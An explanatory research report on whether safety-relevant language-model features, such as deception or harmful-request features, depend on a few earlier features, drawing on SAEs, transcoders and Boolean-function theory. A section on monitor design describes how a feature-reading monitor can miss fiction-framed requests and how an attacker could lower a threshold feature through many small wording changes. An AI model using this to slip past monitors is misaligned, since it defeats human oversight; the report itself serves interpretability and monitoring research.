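# Are safety-relevant features in language models small Boolean functions of earlier features?

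## What is being asked, and why does it matter for safety?

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain how the numbers a neural network computes internally produce its answer. In language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, they usually explain this in terms of *features*, which are internal signals that are active when some concept is present in the text. Some of these concepts bear on safety, such as deception or a user's intent to do harm. Whether such a feature is active depends on what the model computed earlier, which can include a very large number of other features. It is an open question how many of these earlier features matter and how they combine. A short rule involving a handful of them may be enough to determine whether the feature is active, or it may take thousands.

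### Activations, features and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a long list of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. Almost every current model is a transformer, whose layers each have two parts. Attention carries information from one token to another. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) then works on each token separately. It multiplies the list by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. The numbers at any point are the model's *activations*. Both parts add their output to the list they received. The running total, called the residual stream, is therefore the original token representation plus everything the layers have added so far. Because it is a sum, researchers can ask how much an earlier component contributed to a later one.

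Single numbers in those lists are hard to interpret. A neuron, which is one unit inside an MLP, often responds to several unrelated concepts. Researchers have had more success interpreting directions. If the activations at one token are a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, a feature is a direction in that space, and its strength is how far the point lies along that direction. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines a feature more broadly, as any geometric structure in the activations that predicts a concept and causally affects its expression. It cites concepts that a single direction captures badly. Directions are still convenient for asking whether a feature is on or off, because they give one number per feature.

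There may be far more features than dimensions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed how this is possible by training a tiny network to represent five features in two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were always active, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles to each other, and dropped the other three. When the features were rarely active, it fitted in extra ones along overlapping directions. This overlap makes one active feature look like faint activity in its neighbours. But rare features are seldom active together, and a ReLU, a function that turns negative numbers into zero, can filter out small amounts of noise. This packing is called *superposition*. In large language models it remains a hypothesis, and Barez and colleagues point out that neurons can respond to several concepts even when there are enough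 neurons for each concept to have its own.

If superposition holds, a later feature that reads one earlier direction also picks up faint traces of many others, so "depends on three features" can at best mean "depends on three features, plus some noise". Identifying a feature's direction also does not explain how the model computes the feature. Elhage and colleagues expect features to be nonlinear functions of the input, even though the network stores them linearly.

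### How researchers extract features

Nobody hands researchers the list of features, so they train a second, smaller network to find one. The most common kind is the *sparse autoencoder* (SAE). It takes the activations $x$ at one place in the model and computes a strength for each feature $i$,

$$f_i = \text{ReLU}(e_i \cdot x + b_i),$$

where the vector $e_i$ and the number $b_i$ come from training. It then tries to rebuild $x$ as a weighted sum of feature directions, $\sum_i f_i d_i$, plus a constant. Training penalises two things at once, the error in the rebuilt activations and the total strength of the features. The second penalty pushes most strengths to exactly zero, so that a few active features have to account for each token. The full list of features is the *dictionary*.

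Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, did this at the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's production models. Their largest dictionary had about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. About 65% of the features were never active in a sample of ten million tokens. The rebuilt activations left up to 35% of the variance in the originals unexplained. Some features were for deception, power-seeking and dangerous or criminal content, and setting such features by hand changed what the model wrote. The researchers warned against reading much into this, since a model can have a feature for lying without lying, just by knowing what lies are.

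An SAE describes the state of a model at one point. It does not describe the step from one state to the next, and the step is what matters here. A *transcoder* has the same architecture as an SAE but a different target: it reads the input of an MLP and learns to predict that MLP's *output*, so it can stand in for the computation itself. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, explain what this buys. Between an SAE feature before an MLP and one after it lie a great many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, and any link that a researcher measures between the two features holds only for the prompt in hand. With transcoders in place, the direct contribution of an earlier feature $i$ to a later feature $j$ at the same token is

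$$z_i \,(d_i \cdot e_j),$$

the strength of the earlier feature on this prompt, times a number that is the same for every prompt. Contributions that travel through attention need an extra term, which does vary with the prompt.

Their motivating example is close to this report's question. Suppose an experiment on one prompt shows that an earlier feature for Polish surnames makes a later feature fire. The experiment doesn't show whether an English surname would have done the same, or whether the later feature stays off in some prompts where the Polish-surname feature is on. The answers to these questions for every combination of earlier features make up a Boolean function.

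(The choice of dictionary can matter to the result: *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) found that many transcoder features are close copies of single neurons.)

### Boolean functions, and turning strengths into on and off

A Boolean function takes inputs that are each on or off and returns a single on or off. One can write it as a table with a row for every combination of inputs. Three inputs give 8 rows and 256 possible functions, since the output in each row can be on or off. Ten inputs give 1,024 rows.

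Suppose a model has a "harmful request" feature in a late layer that turns on only when two earlier features, "asks for instructions" and "dangerous substance", are on and a third, "fiction", is off. Asking how to make a nerve agent at home turns it on. Asking what a nerve agent *is* does not, because that isn't a request for instructions, and asking for a bread recipe does not, because no dangerous substance is involved. Asking for a scene in which a character makes the agent does not turn it on either, because "fiction" is on. The feature is on in exactly one of the 8 rows of its truth table.

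Real features vary in strength, so treating them as Boolean requires choosing a threshold above which a feature counts as on. For a plain SAE or transcoder, the natural threshold is zero. Some newer SAEs use JumpReLU, a function with a separate learned threshold for each feature that sets everything below it to zero. Others keep only the $k$ strongest features at each token, which complicates our question because whether a feature is on then depends partly on how strong the other features are.

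Ignoring the strengths of features can also change the rule. Suppose the harmful-request feature adds the strengths of "asks for instructions" and "dangerous substance", subtracts the strength of "fiction" and a further 1.5, and fires if the result is positive. When every input is 0 or 1, this matches the invented rule exactly, because the result is positive only when the first two inputs are 1 and "fiction" is 0. But if "dangerous substance" reaches a strength of 3, as it might in an encyclopedia article about nerve agents, and the other two inputs are 0, the result is 3 − 1.5 = 1.5. The feature then fires even though nobody has asked for anything. This would look like an exception in a table that records only whether each feature is on or off, although the model's arithmetic is the same.

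The evidence on how often this happens in practice is mixed. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tested it most directly in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained small transformers on Python code with nearly all weights forced to zero, and found the parts of each model that perform simple tasks such as closing a quotation mark. They then made every unit in those parts take one of two values, with the cut halfway between them. The models could often still do the task, although the results were noisy. Some units originally took more than two values. One took three, for text outside a list, inside a list, and inside a list within a list, while the values of others grew steadily as the text went on. Two on/off inputs ("inside at least one list" and "inside at least two") carry the same information as the three-valued unit, but the steadily growing units are harder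 to describe with on/off values.

Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, trained SAEs and transcoders whose features can only be 0 or 1. They did this because many ordinary features are interpretable at high strength but not at low strength. For example, one ordinary feature fired inside Python documentation strings in the top 70% of its range and on all sorts of text below that. The binary features were easier to describe on average, but they reproduced the model less accurately. A few of them also fired very often, the most frequent on more than half of all tokens, and nobody could interpret these. When the researchers weighted features by how often they fire, the binary features were no longer easier to describe than ordinary ones. They suspect that the information carried by low strengths had moved into the features that fire most often.

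Two other results are more encouraging. *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) reports no significant extra loss of information from a different binary design. In *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025), text classifiers that saw only whether each SAE feature was above zero beat classifiers trained on the model's raw activations. But classifying text is an easier test, because a later layer may use activation strengths that a classifier doesn't need. When Quirke and colleagues patched their binary features into the model they came from, it predicted the next token less well than with ordinary features patched in. When Gao and colleagues forced the model's own units to two values, the model could often still do its tasks, but they used models built to be simple. Treating features as on or off looks like a usable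 approximation, but somebody should measure its error for each feature.

### Three possible answers

The question is how many earlier features we need to predict a later one on nearly all the text the model processes, and what form the rule takes. A later feature is always some function of the model's full earlier state, because the model computes it from nothing else. We say "nearly all" because, with a dictionary of millions of features, we shouldn't expect three to determine a fourth without exception.

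The feature may be a function of only a few earlier features, like the invented example. In that case the function's form hardly matters, because any Boolean function of three inputs fits in a truth table with 8 rows.

The harmful-request feature may be a simple function of very many inputs. For example, 5,000 earlier features (such as "laboratory glassware", "asks about quantities" and "impatient tone") might each push it slightly up or down, and it might fire when the total passes a threshold. This rule is easy to state, with one weight per input and a threshold. But no single input determines the result, so switching off "dangerous substance" would usually leave it unchanged.

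The feature may instead be a complicated function of many inputs, in which the effect of each depends on the others. For example, "fiction" might turn the feature off, unless the user wants exact quantities, unless the setting is an exam, and so on through dozens of conditions with no pattern that shortens the list. Writing out such a function of forty inputs takes a table of about a trillion rows. Mathematicians have several exact measures of how complicated a function is, and a function can be simple by one measure but complicated by another.

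I think a mixture is more likely than any of the pure cases. For example, three features might determine the outcome on 95% of prompts, while a thousand weak ones determine it on the rest.

### Why a monitor's designer would care

A monitor is a system that watches a model in use and flags signs of danger. A monitor that needs very little compute could read a single feature and raise an alarm whenever it is on. Its designer needs to know when the alarm will stay silent. If the harmful-request feature follows the three-input rule, she can find those cases in the table. A request framed as fiction turns the feature off, even if the story contains a working recipe, so she adds a separate check for that row. If 5,000 weak inputs feed the feature, there is no such row to patch, and an attacker can bring the total below the threshold through many small changes of wording. If the rule is complicated,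 correct results on a million test prompts may be little evidence about the next one. Barez and colleagues say that watching a model's behaviour is not enough in some cases, including when a model may have hidden intentions or when guarantees must hold beyond the tested inputs. The same concern applies to audits before release.

### How thin the direct evidence is

No study has switched the upstream features of a safety-relevant feature in a large model on and off in all the combinations that matter and recorded the resulting function. *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (2026) comes fairly close. It describes ten linked deception features, two of which, "Obscuring information" and "secrets/confidentiality", each account for 60% of the input features in the circuit, against an average of 16% for the others. Steering those two together had a stronger effect than steering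 other pairs. These results suggest that influence is concentrated in a few features, but they don't show the function that combines the inputs, and a feature with two prominent inputs could still have hundreds of minor ones.

The question is hard to answer partly because each of the usual experiments misses some inputs. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) sorts the links inside a model into AND gates, OR gates and plain sums, and proves that neither of the two standard kinds of intervention recovers all of them. One kind disables inputs. On a prompt where the invented feature is on, disabling "dangerous substance" turns it off, so the experimenter finds that input. But if the feature needs either "dangerous substance" or "weapon", and both are on, disabling just one changes nothing, and the experimenter may conclude that neither matters. The other kind starts with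 everything off and restores one input at a time. This finds the inputs to an OR but misses the inputs to an AND, which must all be on together.

The rest of the evidence comes from neighbouring fields: theorems about Boolean functions, results on how hard it is to find a function's relevant inputs, experiments on which functions transformers learn easily, and measurements of links between features mostly unrelated to safety. Each needs some adapting before it applies here. For example, much of the mathematics assumes that every input is on half the time. But in Templeton and colleagues' largest dictionary, fewer than one feature in 100,000 is on at a typical token.

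## How is the complexity of a Boolean function measured?

The usual way to measure a Boolean function's complexity starts with rewriting the function as a polynomial, which shows how many inputs the function combines at once and how much each input matters. Unless noted otherwise, each input is on half the time, independently of the others.

### Turning a rule into a polynomial

Write 1 for anything that is on and −1 for anything that is off. Every Boolean function $f$ of $n$ inputs then equals exactly one sum of products of its inputs,

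$$f(x) = \sum_{S} \hat f(S) \prod_{i \in S} x_i,$$

with one term for each set $S$ of inputs. The empty set contributes a constant, and no input needs to appear squared, because $x_i^2$ is always 1. This sum is the function's *Fourier expansion*. The coefficient $\hat f(S)$ is the average of $f$ times the product, taken over all $2^n$ combinations of inputs, so it measures how closely that product tracks the function. The squares of the coefficients always add up to 1. Mathematicians call each square the *weight* on its term.

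The *degree* of $f$ is the number of inputs in the largest product that has a nonzero coefficient.

Take three functions of three inputs. AND is on when all three inputs are on, majority when at least two are, and parity when an odd number are. Their expansions are

$$\text{AND} = -\tfrac34 + \tfrac14(x_1+x_2+x_3) + \tfrac14(x_1x_2+x_1x_3+x_2x_3) + \tfrac14 x_1x_2x_3,$$

$$\text{Majority} = \tfrac12(x_1+x_2+x_3) - \tfrac12 x_1x_2x_3,$$

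$$\text{Parity} = x_1x_2x_3.$$

The line for AND is built from $(1+x_i)/2$, which is 1 when an input is on and 0 when it is off. Multiplying these terms for all three inputs gives 1 only if every input is on, and doubling the result and subtracting 1 converts it to the ±1 scale. As a check on the line for majority, two inputs on and one off give a sum of 1 and a product of −1, so the result is ½ + ½ = 1.

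The invented harmful-request rule is AND with its third input, "fiction", reversed. Replacing $x_3$ with $-x_3$ changes some signs in the expansion but leaves the degree at 3. AND, majority and parity all have degree 3, so degree alone doesn't separate them, but they differ in how their weight is distributed. AND has 9/16 of its weight on the constant because it is off for seven of the eight input combinations. Majority has 3/4 of its weight on single inputs, and parity has all of its weight on the triple product.

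### Influence and decision trees

The *influence* of an input is the probability, over random combinations of input values, that flipping it changes the function's value. Each input of a three-input AND has influence 1/4, because flipping it changes the value only when the other two are both on. For three-input majority the influence is 1/2, because the other two have to disagree. For parity it is 1, because every flip changes the value.

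The same numbers come out of the expansion, since an input's influence is the total weight on the terms that contain it. In AND, $x_1$ appears in four terms with weight 1/16 each. Adding the influences of all inputs gives the *total influence*, or average sensitivity,

$$I(f) = \sum_S |S|\, \hat f(S)^2,$$

because a term with three inputs contributes to three of the influences. Total influence is thus the average size of a term, counted by weight, and it can't exceed the degree. It is also the average number of inputs that could each, on their own, flip the output.

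A *decision tree* evaluates the function by reading one input at a time, and each value determines which input to read next. Its depth is the largest number of inputs it ever reads. All three functions need depth 3, but a tree for AND can stop at the first input that is off, and a tree for majority can stop as soon as two inputs agree.

| Function of three inputs | Degree | Influence of each input | Total influence | Tree depth | Inputs read on average |
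|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 3 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 3 | 1.75 |
| Majority | 3 | 1/2 | 3/2 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Parity | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The number of inputs a decision tree reads in the worst case can be a poor guide to the number it reads on average. *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (Turturean, 2026) gives the example of a function that is on if $x_1$ is on, or if all the other inputs are. With 1,000 inputs, any decision tree that computes it has depth at least 999. Yet reading $x_1$ and then the others in order, stopping as soon as the answer is certain, takes fewer than two reads on average.

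O'Donnell, Saks, Schramm and Servedio proved in 2005 that a function's variance is at most the sum, over all inputs, of the input's influence times the probability that a decision tree computing the function reads it. On the ±1 scale, the variance is 1 minus the weight on the constant, which is 7/16 for an AND of three inputs. The sum is also 7/16, because the tree reads 1.75 inputs on average and each has influence 1/4. So if a few reads usually settle a function that isn't nearly constant, at least one of its inputs must be influential.

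### Low degree means few inputs

A function that depends on at most $k$ of its inputs is a *k-junta*. A safety-relevant feature depends on few earlier features if it is a $k$-junta of them for small $k$. In the early 1990s Nisan and Szegedy proved that a Boolean function of degree $d$ depends on at most $d \cdot 2^{d-1}$ inputs. This limit is 1 input for degree 1, 4 for degree 2, and 12 for degree 3, however many inputs are available.

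The proof starts by setting one input that matters to 1 and then to −1, and halving the difference between the two results. This gives a polynomial of degree at most $d-1$ that is nonzero exactly where flipping that input changes the output. Any polynomial of that degree that isn't zero everywhere is nonzero on at least a fraction $1/2^{d-1}$ of all input combinations, so every input that matters has influence of at least $1/2^{d-1}$. The influences add up to at most $d$, so at most $d \cdot 2^{d-1}$ inputs can matter.

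Wellens later showed that a function of degree $d$ also uses at most 4.41 times $2^d$ inputs, which is the tighter bound from degree 9 upwards. Any such bound must grow exponentially, since some functions of degree $d$ use about 1.5 times $2^d$ inputs.

If a deception feature had degree 3 in the features of an earlier layer, at most 12 of the millions of features in the dictionary could affect it, which would greatly help an auditor. But exact degree is fragile, so a useful theorem has to tolerate rare exceptions. If a three-input rule is given one exception, triggered by one particular combination of forty other features, its degree jumps to 40 or more, even though the output changes on less than one combination in a trillion.

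Kindler and Safra proved that if all but a small amount of a function's weight sits on terms of degree at most $d$, then the function agrees with some Boolean function of degree $d$ on nearly all input combinations. The share of disagreements is at most the weight on higher-degree terms times a constant that depends on $d$. By Nisan and Szegedy's bound, the original function is then close to a junta on at most $d \cdot 2^{d-1}$ inputs. The result requires the weight on higher-degree terms to be small. For example, majority on a very large number of inputs has about 64% of its weight on single inputs, but it is not close to any one of them.

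Friedgut's junta theorem (1998) starts from total influence instead. If a function has total influence $K$, then for any error rate $\varepsilon$ there is a junta on $2^{O(K/\varepsilon)}$ inputs that agrees with it on all but a fraction $\varepsilon$ of input combinations. (The $O$ hides a constant factor.) The junta's size again doesn't depend on the total number of inputs. The proof keeps only the inputs whose influence exceeds a small cutoff. This works because total influence is the average size of a term, so terms much larger than $K/\varepsilon$ carry little weight. A separate inequality shows that inputs of low influence contribute little to the smaller terms.

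The exponential makes the theorem much weaker in practice than it sounds. Even if the hidden constant were 1, a total influence of 3 and an error of 5% would allow $2^{60}$ inputs. A better proof can't remove the exponential, because the *tribes* function, invented by Ben-Or and Linial, requires it. The inputs of this function are divided into groups, and the function is on if every input in at least one group is on. For 1,024 groups of ten, or 10,240 inputs, Turturean's formula gives an influence of about 0.0007 for each input and about 7.4 in total, which is tiny compared with the number of inputs. But the groups all matter equally, so an approximation that ignores most of them can do little better than guessing. A harmful-request feature could plausibly have roughly this shape, since there are many unrelated kinds of harmful request.

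The *sensitivity* of a function is the largest number of inputs that can each flip the output on their own at a single combination of input values. This is close to what an experimenter tests by switching off features one at a time. With three inputs, sensitivity is 3 for AND (when everything is on), 2 for majority and 3 for parity. In 2019 Hao Huang proved that sensitivity is at least the square root of the degree, which had been an open problem for almost thirty years. So if no combination has more than two inputs that can flip the output alone, the degree is at most 4 and at most 32 inputs matter. Degree, sensitivity and decision-tree depth are all bounded by fixed powers of one another, so a function with a low value on any one of them has fairly low values on the others. But sensitivity is a maximum over all $2^n$ combinations. Testing a thousand prompts gives the average number of inputs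 that can flip the output on those prompts, and may miss the combination where that number is highest.

### A linear rule can still have thousands of inputs

Interpretability researchers often detect a concept with a *linear probe*, a linear classifier trained on a model's activations. A probe that works well shows that the concept has a simple origin in one sense, but it doesn't limit how many inputs the concept depends on.

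The relevant measure is *threshold degree*, the smallest degree of any polynomial that is positive wherever the function is on and negative wherever it is off. Only the sign has to match, so the threshold degree can be far lower than the Fourier degree. AND has the sign of $x_1+x_2+x_3-2$ and majority has the sign of $x_1+x_2+x_3$, so both have threshold degree 1. Functions of threshold degree 1 are called linear threshold functions. Parity has threshold degree 3, because any polynomial with the same sign as $x_1x_2x_3$ everywhere correlates positively with that product and so must contain it as a term.

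Majority on any odd number of inputs has threshold degree 1, but its Fourier degree equals the number of inputs. With 5,001 inputs, much like the invented case with 5,000 weak ones, each input has an influence of only about 1.1%, and no small set of them predicts the result well. A guess based on the majority of 100 inputs is right about 55% of the time. Being right 90% of the time requires about 90% of the inputs.

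A linear threshold function can depend on only a few inputs. If one weight is larger than all the others combined, that input alone determines the output. How many inputs matter depends on how the weights are distributed, which a probe's accuracy does not indicate.

There is a limit to how erratic a function of low threshold degree can be. Gotsman and Linial conjectured in 1994 that its total influence is at most of the order of $d\sqrt{n}$, where $d$ is the threshold degree and $n$ the number of inputs. Kane (2012), in *The Correct Exponent for the Gotsman-Linial Conjecture*, proved a bound with the right power of $n$ for each fixed $d$, but with extra logarithmic factors. OpenAI proved the conjecture in this form in October 2026, as Grebennikov (2026), in *Optimal bound for the polynomial Littlewood-Offord problem*, records. (Gotsman and Linial's original version specified the exact maximum,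 and that version is false.)

With 10,000 inputs, majority has the largest total influence of any linear threshold function, about 80, while parity has a total influence of 10,000. An experimenter who measured a total influence in the thousands could therefore rule out a linear threshold function. A measurement as low as 80 would be less informative, because that is still far too high for Friedgut's theorem to give a useful junta.

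### The Aaronson–Ambainis theorem

Nisan and Szegedy's proof relies on the output being strictly on or off, which often isn't the case. The strength of a feature varies, and even for a Boolean feature, one may only want the probability that it is on, given partial knowledge of the inputs. These quantities are polynomials with values anywhere between 0 and 1, and such a polynomial can have low degree and still depend on every input. For example, the fraction of inputs that are on has degree 1 but depends on all $n$ inputs, each of which changes it by $1/n$.

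For these polynomials, an input's influence is the average squared change in value when that input flips, which for a 0/1 function equals the probability that the value changes. Aaronson and Ambainis conjectured that every such polynomial of low degree that isn't nearly constant has at least one input with substantial influence. They wanted to use this to show that quantum computers have no enormous advantage on yes-or-no questions about random data. Before 2026, the best general lower bounds on that influence shrank exponentially as the degree grew.

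Turturean proved the conjecture in November 2026, with a research system that ran an unreleased Anthropic model, and the proof assistant Lean has checked the proof. If a polynomial $p$ has degree $d$, values between 0 and 1, and variance $v$, then some input $i$ satisfies

$$\text{Inf}_i(p) \;\geq\; c\,\frac{v^{5/2}}{d^6},$$

where $c$ is about 0.0025. At constant variance, the bound falls like $1/d^6$ and doesn't depend on the number of inputs at all.

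The case of degree 1 shows why bounded values matter. On the ±1 scale, let $f = a_0 + \sum_i a_i x_i$ always lie between −1 and 1. If every $x_i$ has the same sign as $a_i$, then $f = a_0 + \sum_i |a_i|$, and if every sign is flipped, then $f = a_0 - \sum_i |a_i|$. Both values lie between −1 and 1, so $\sum_i |a_i| \le 1$. The variance is therefore $\sum_i a_i^2 \le \max_i |a_i| \sum_i |a_i| \le \max_i |a_i|$. The input with the largest $|a_i|$ has influence $a_i^2$, which is at least the variance squared. Many tiny contributions can't add up to a large variance without pushing $f$ out of bounds on some inputs.

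The theorem also requires low degree. Majority on $n$ inputs has degree $n$, and although it is bounded and has the largest possible variance, every influence is at most $1/\sqrt n$.

For higher degrees, the proof uses *certificates*. A certificate for an output is a set of inputs whose current values already force that output. For AND, one input that is off is a certificate for "off", while a certificate for "on" needs all three. Any certificate for "on" shares at least one input with any certificate for "off", since otherwise a single combination could satisfy both. If all the certificates are small, some inputs must appear in many of them, and those inputs are candidates for high influence. Blanc, Docter and colleagues (2026), in *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture*, explain how a weighted version of this idea handles values between 0 and 1. At each combination, every input gets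 a weight, chosen so that changing any group of inputs moves $p$ by no more than the group's total weight. For a polynomial of degree $d$, the weights can always be chosen to add up to about $d^2$ or less. Turturean's main new inequality shows that a Boolean function has an influential input if it has certificates of low total weight for both outputs, and he applies it to the functions "is $p$ above $t$?" for different levels $t$.

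The guaranteed influence is tiny in any realistic case. At degree 3 and the highest possible variance, it is about one in ten million, too small for any experiment on a language model to detect. For a function that is strictly on or off, Nisan and Szegedy's argument already guarantees every relevant input an influence of at least 1/4 at degree 3. The new theorem's bound falls much more slowly as the degree rises, and it also covers functions that take values between on and off.

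### Why a single decision can have a short explanation

The theorem's main use is to justify a simple procedure, which Aaronson (2026) describes in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*. The procedure finds an influential input, reads it, and repeats until no influential input is left. The polynomial is then nearly constant, and its value is almost certain.

Physical Superintelligence's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), the announcement from Turturean's company, illustrates influence with a polynomial that is small enough to follow by hand,

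$$p = 0.1 + 0.5x_4 + 0.2x_1x_2 + 0.1x_3,$$

where the inputs are now 0 or 1. The influence of $x_4$ is 0.25, that of $x_1$ and $x_2$ is 0.02 each, and that of $x_3$ is 0.01. Suppose an error of 0.05 is acceptable. Read $x_4$ first. Then read $x_1$. If it is 0, the product $x_1x_2$ vanishes, so $x_2$ has stopped mattering and only the small term with $x_3$ remains unknown. If $x_1$ is 1, read $x_2$ as well. Either way, guessing the midpoint for $x_3$ gives an answer within 0.05 after two or three reads.

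The total influence in this example starts at 0.30. Reading $x_4$ lowers it to 0.05, and reading $x_1$ then brings it to either 0.01 or 0.05, which averages 0.03. Each time, the expected total falls by exactly the influence of the input just read. *A short proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture via the completion framework* (Huffstutler, Miloschewsky and Podder, 2026) uses the same identity for Boolean functions, and it explains why the procedure has to stop. A polynomial of degree $d$ with values between 0 and 1 starts with a total influence of at most $d$. While its remaining variance is above some cutoff, the Aaronson–Ambainis theorem guarantees an input whose influence is at least a fixed amount. Total influence can't go below zero, so the expected number of reads is at most $d$ divided by that amount. A few combinations may take much longer, and the procedure stops early on those.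 The result is a decision tree that gives nearly the right value on most combinations, with a depth that grows only as a power of the degree.

However, Turturean's exponents are large. They give a bound of $(2d)^8\varepsilon^{-14}\delta^{-8}$ reads for an answer within $\varepsilon$ on all but a fraction $\delta$ of combinations. At degree 3, with $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ both set to 0.1, that is more than $10^{28}$ reads, far more than the number of features in any dictionary. The theorem therefore establishes a general pattern but doesn't help in choosing how many features to inspect. A guarantee for most combinations also may not hold for most prompts, because real features are rare and correlated. *Distributional Variants of the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture* (2026) extends the statement to some other distributions. *On the Proof of Friedgut's DNF Conjecture* (Filmus and Minzer, 2026)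 shows that for rare inputs the counterpart of a junta is a list of if-then rules, which is a more complicated object.

The pattern still matters for interpretability because it distinguishes the total number of inputs a rule has from the number needed to explain one decision. Suppose a tree of depth ten has a different feature at every branching point and outputs the value of the last feature read. It involves 1,023 features, but each decision depends on a path of only ten. Its total influence is 5.5, so an experimenter who flips features one at a time on a single prompt would find about five or six that change the output, and could wrongly conclude that the rule has only five or six inputs. Other prompts would turn up different features. Knowing that each decision has a short path also doesn't reveal which features are on it, and finding them takes further work.

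Short explanations may also exist for only one of the two outputs. The tribes function with 1,024 groups of ten has degree 10,240, so the Aaronson–Ambainis theorem isn't useful for it. When the function is on, one complete group of ten inputs explains why. When it is off, a certificate must include an input that is off from every group, so it needs at least 1,024 inputs. If a harmful-request feature worked like this, an auditor could explain each activation with ten features, but would have to check all 1,024 groups to explain why the feature stayed off on a suspicious prompt.

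## Do these theorems hold when features are rare and correlated?

Only some of the theorems still hold. The classical versions assume that inputs are independent and on half the time. Dictionary features are almost always off, and features like "laboratory glassware" and "dangerous substance" tend to appear in the same texts. The bounds for exact degree still hold when features are rare, but the bounds for approximate degree change. When features are correlated, it can be ambiguous which inputs a feature depends on.

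### Inputs that are rarely on

In the *p-biased cube*, each input is on with probability $p$, independently of the others, and $p$ can be far below one half. The Fourier expansion needs new building blocks. With $x_i$ equal to 0 or 1, each input enters as

$$\frac{x_i - p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}},$$

which has average 0 and variance 1. Products of these terms are uncorrelated, so the squared coefficients of the non-constant terms add up to the variance of $f$. Real features differ in how often they are on, and *Concentration on the Boolean hypercube via pathwise stochastic analysis* (2019) gives the version in which every input has its own probability.

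A function's degree is a property of its polynomial and doesn't depend on $p$, so Nisan and Szegedy's limit of 12 inputs at degree 3 holds even for features that are on once in a million tokens. But the limit applies only if a degree-3 polynomial matches the function on every combination of inputs, including those that no text produces.

Influence needs a new definition for rare features, because flipping a rare input nearly always means turning it on, which seldom happens in practice. *A Resolution of Friedgut's Conjecture on Influential Coalitions* (Chattopadhyay and Gurumukhani, 2026) uses the standard alternative, which is the probability that redrawing an input from its own distribution changes the output.

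### An OR of 200 rare features

Suppose a "dangerous substance" feature turns on whenever at least one of 200 upstream features is on, one for each substance. The upstream features are independent, and each is on for 1 input in 1,000. All 200 are off with probability $0.999^{200} \approx 0.819$, so the "dangerous substance" feature is on about 18% of the time and has variance $0.819 \times 0.181 \approx 0.148$.

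The best linear prediction is 0.017 plus 0.819 times the number of upstream features that are on. It gives 0.02 when none are on, 0.84 when one is, and 1.66 when two are. The last value is badly wrong, but two or more are on less than 2% of the time. To find the share of variance that the linear function explains, note that each single-input coefficient is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ times the probability that the other 199 inputs are off. The share is therefore

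$$\frac{200 \times 0.001 \times 0.999 \times (0.999^{199})^2}{0.148} \approx 0.90.$$

Even the best possible function of only ten inputs explains just 4.5% of the variance. If any of the ten is on, the output is certainly on. Otherwise, the best prediction is the chance that at least one of the other 190 is on, about 0.17. All ten are off 99% of the time, so the prediction rarely changes. With fifty inputs, the best function explains 23%, and it takes 182 to match the linear function's 90%.

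So this rule is nearly of degree 1 but can't be reduced to a short list of inputs. That can't happen when the inputs are fair coin flips, because Friedgut, Kalai and Naor proved that a Boolean function close enough to linear must be close to a function of a single input.

The two definitions of influence also give very different totals for this rule. Flipping any one of the 200 inputs changes the output with probability 0.82, for a total of 164. Redrawing an input changes the output with probability 0.0016, for a total of 0.33. Each input would therefore look powerful to an experimenter who turns upstream features on by hand, but nearly irrelevant to one who only observes ordinary text.

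### Sparse juntas

Kindler and Safra's theorem says that a nearly low-degree function is close to a junta, a function that depends on a bounded number of inputs. The theorem has a version for rare inputs, each active with small probability $p$, but the junta may then need on the order of $1/p^{4d}$ inputs, where $d$ is the degree. At $p = 0.001$ and $d = 1$, that is about a trillion inputs, more than the number of features in any dictionary.

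Dinur, Filmus and Harsha (2024), in *Sparse juntas on the biased hypercube*, showed that a *sparse junta* takes the junta's place. A sparse junta is a polynomial that sums products of 0/1 inputs, with whole-number coefficients of limited size. It may contain a great many products, but on average only a bounded number of them are on at once, even after one turns on a few chosen inputs. If some polynomial of degree $d$ predicts a Boolean function $f$ with mean squared error $\varepsilon$, then rounding the value of some degree-$d$ sparse junta to 0 or 1 gives $f$ up to an error of order $\varepsilon$. They also limit how often the sparse junta can take values other than 0 and 1. With that condition the converse also holds, so the theorem describes exactly which functions are nearly low-degree.

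At degree 1, the only possibilities are an OR of at most $C\sqrt{\varepsilon}/p$ inputs (for some constant $C$), the negation of such an OR, or a function of at most one input. The example fits because its $\varepsilon$ is about 0.014, which makes $\sqrt{\varepsilon}/p$ about 120, the same order of magnitude as its 200 inputs. The polynomial $g$ is the sum of the inputs, and rounding it gives the OR.

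At degree 2, $g$ could be a sum of pairs such as "asks for instructions" times "nerve agent". With $p = 0.001$, the theorem allows roughly 1,000 pairs containing any given feature and a million pairs in total, each multiplied by a constant. A "sparse" rule can therefore be very long, provided that little of it is active at any moment.

The proof makes this less surprising. Dinur and colleagues pick a random subset of the inputs, including each with probability $2p$, hold the rest off, and toss a fair coin for each input in the subset. Each input is still on with probability $p$ overall, but the coins inside the subset are fair, so Kindler and Safra's original theorem applies and yields a small junta. They then show that the juntas from overlapping subsets mostly agree, and combine them. In the OR example, a subset contains 0.4 inputs on average, so each junta is tiny, although together the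 juntas involve all 200 inputs.

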